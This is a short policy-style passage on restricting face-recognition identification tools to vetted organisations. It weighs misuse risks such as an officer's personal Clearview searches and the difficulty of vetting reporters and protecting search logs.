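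Restricting identification tools to vetted users preserves the uses that require naming strangers. When Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition software in 2020, it continued to allow its use by Thorn and two other organisations that search for missing children and trafficking victims. The arrangement works best when the vetted users are a few organisations that have a narrow purpose and record every search. It protects a victim less well if her abuser has access through his job. An officer in Evansville, for example, used Clearview for personal searches. Requiring a case number and a second person's approval would make such misuse harder.

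Reporters are much harder to vet than charities. A government that issues press cards can deny them to its critics, and many investigators are freelancers or volunteers. A qualified reporter could also identify the airline passenger and publish her name, so the decision to protect her would rest with an editor. The record of searches is also a risk, because it reveals whom a reporter is investigating. An independent auditor could hold the record instead of the company, but a court might still order the auditor to hand it over.
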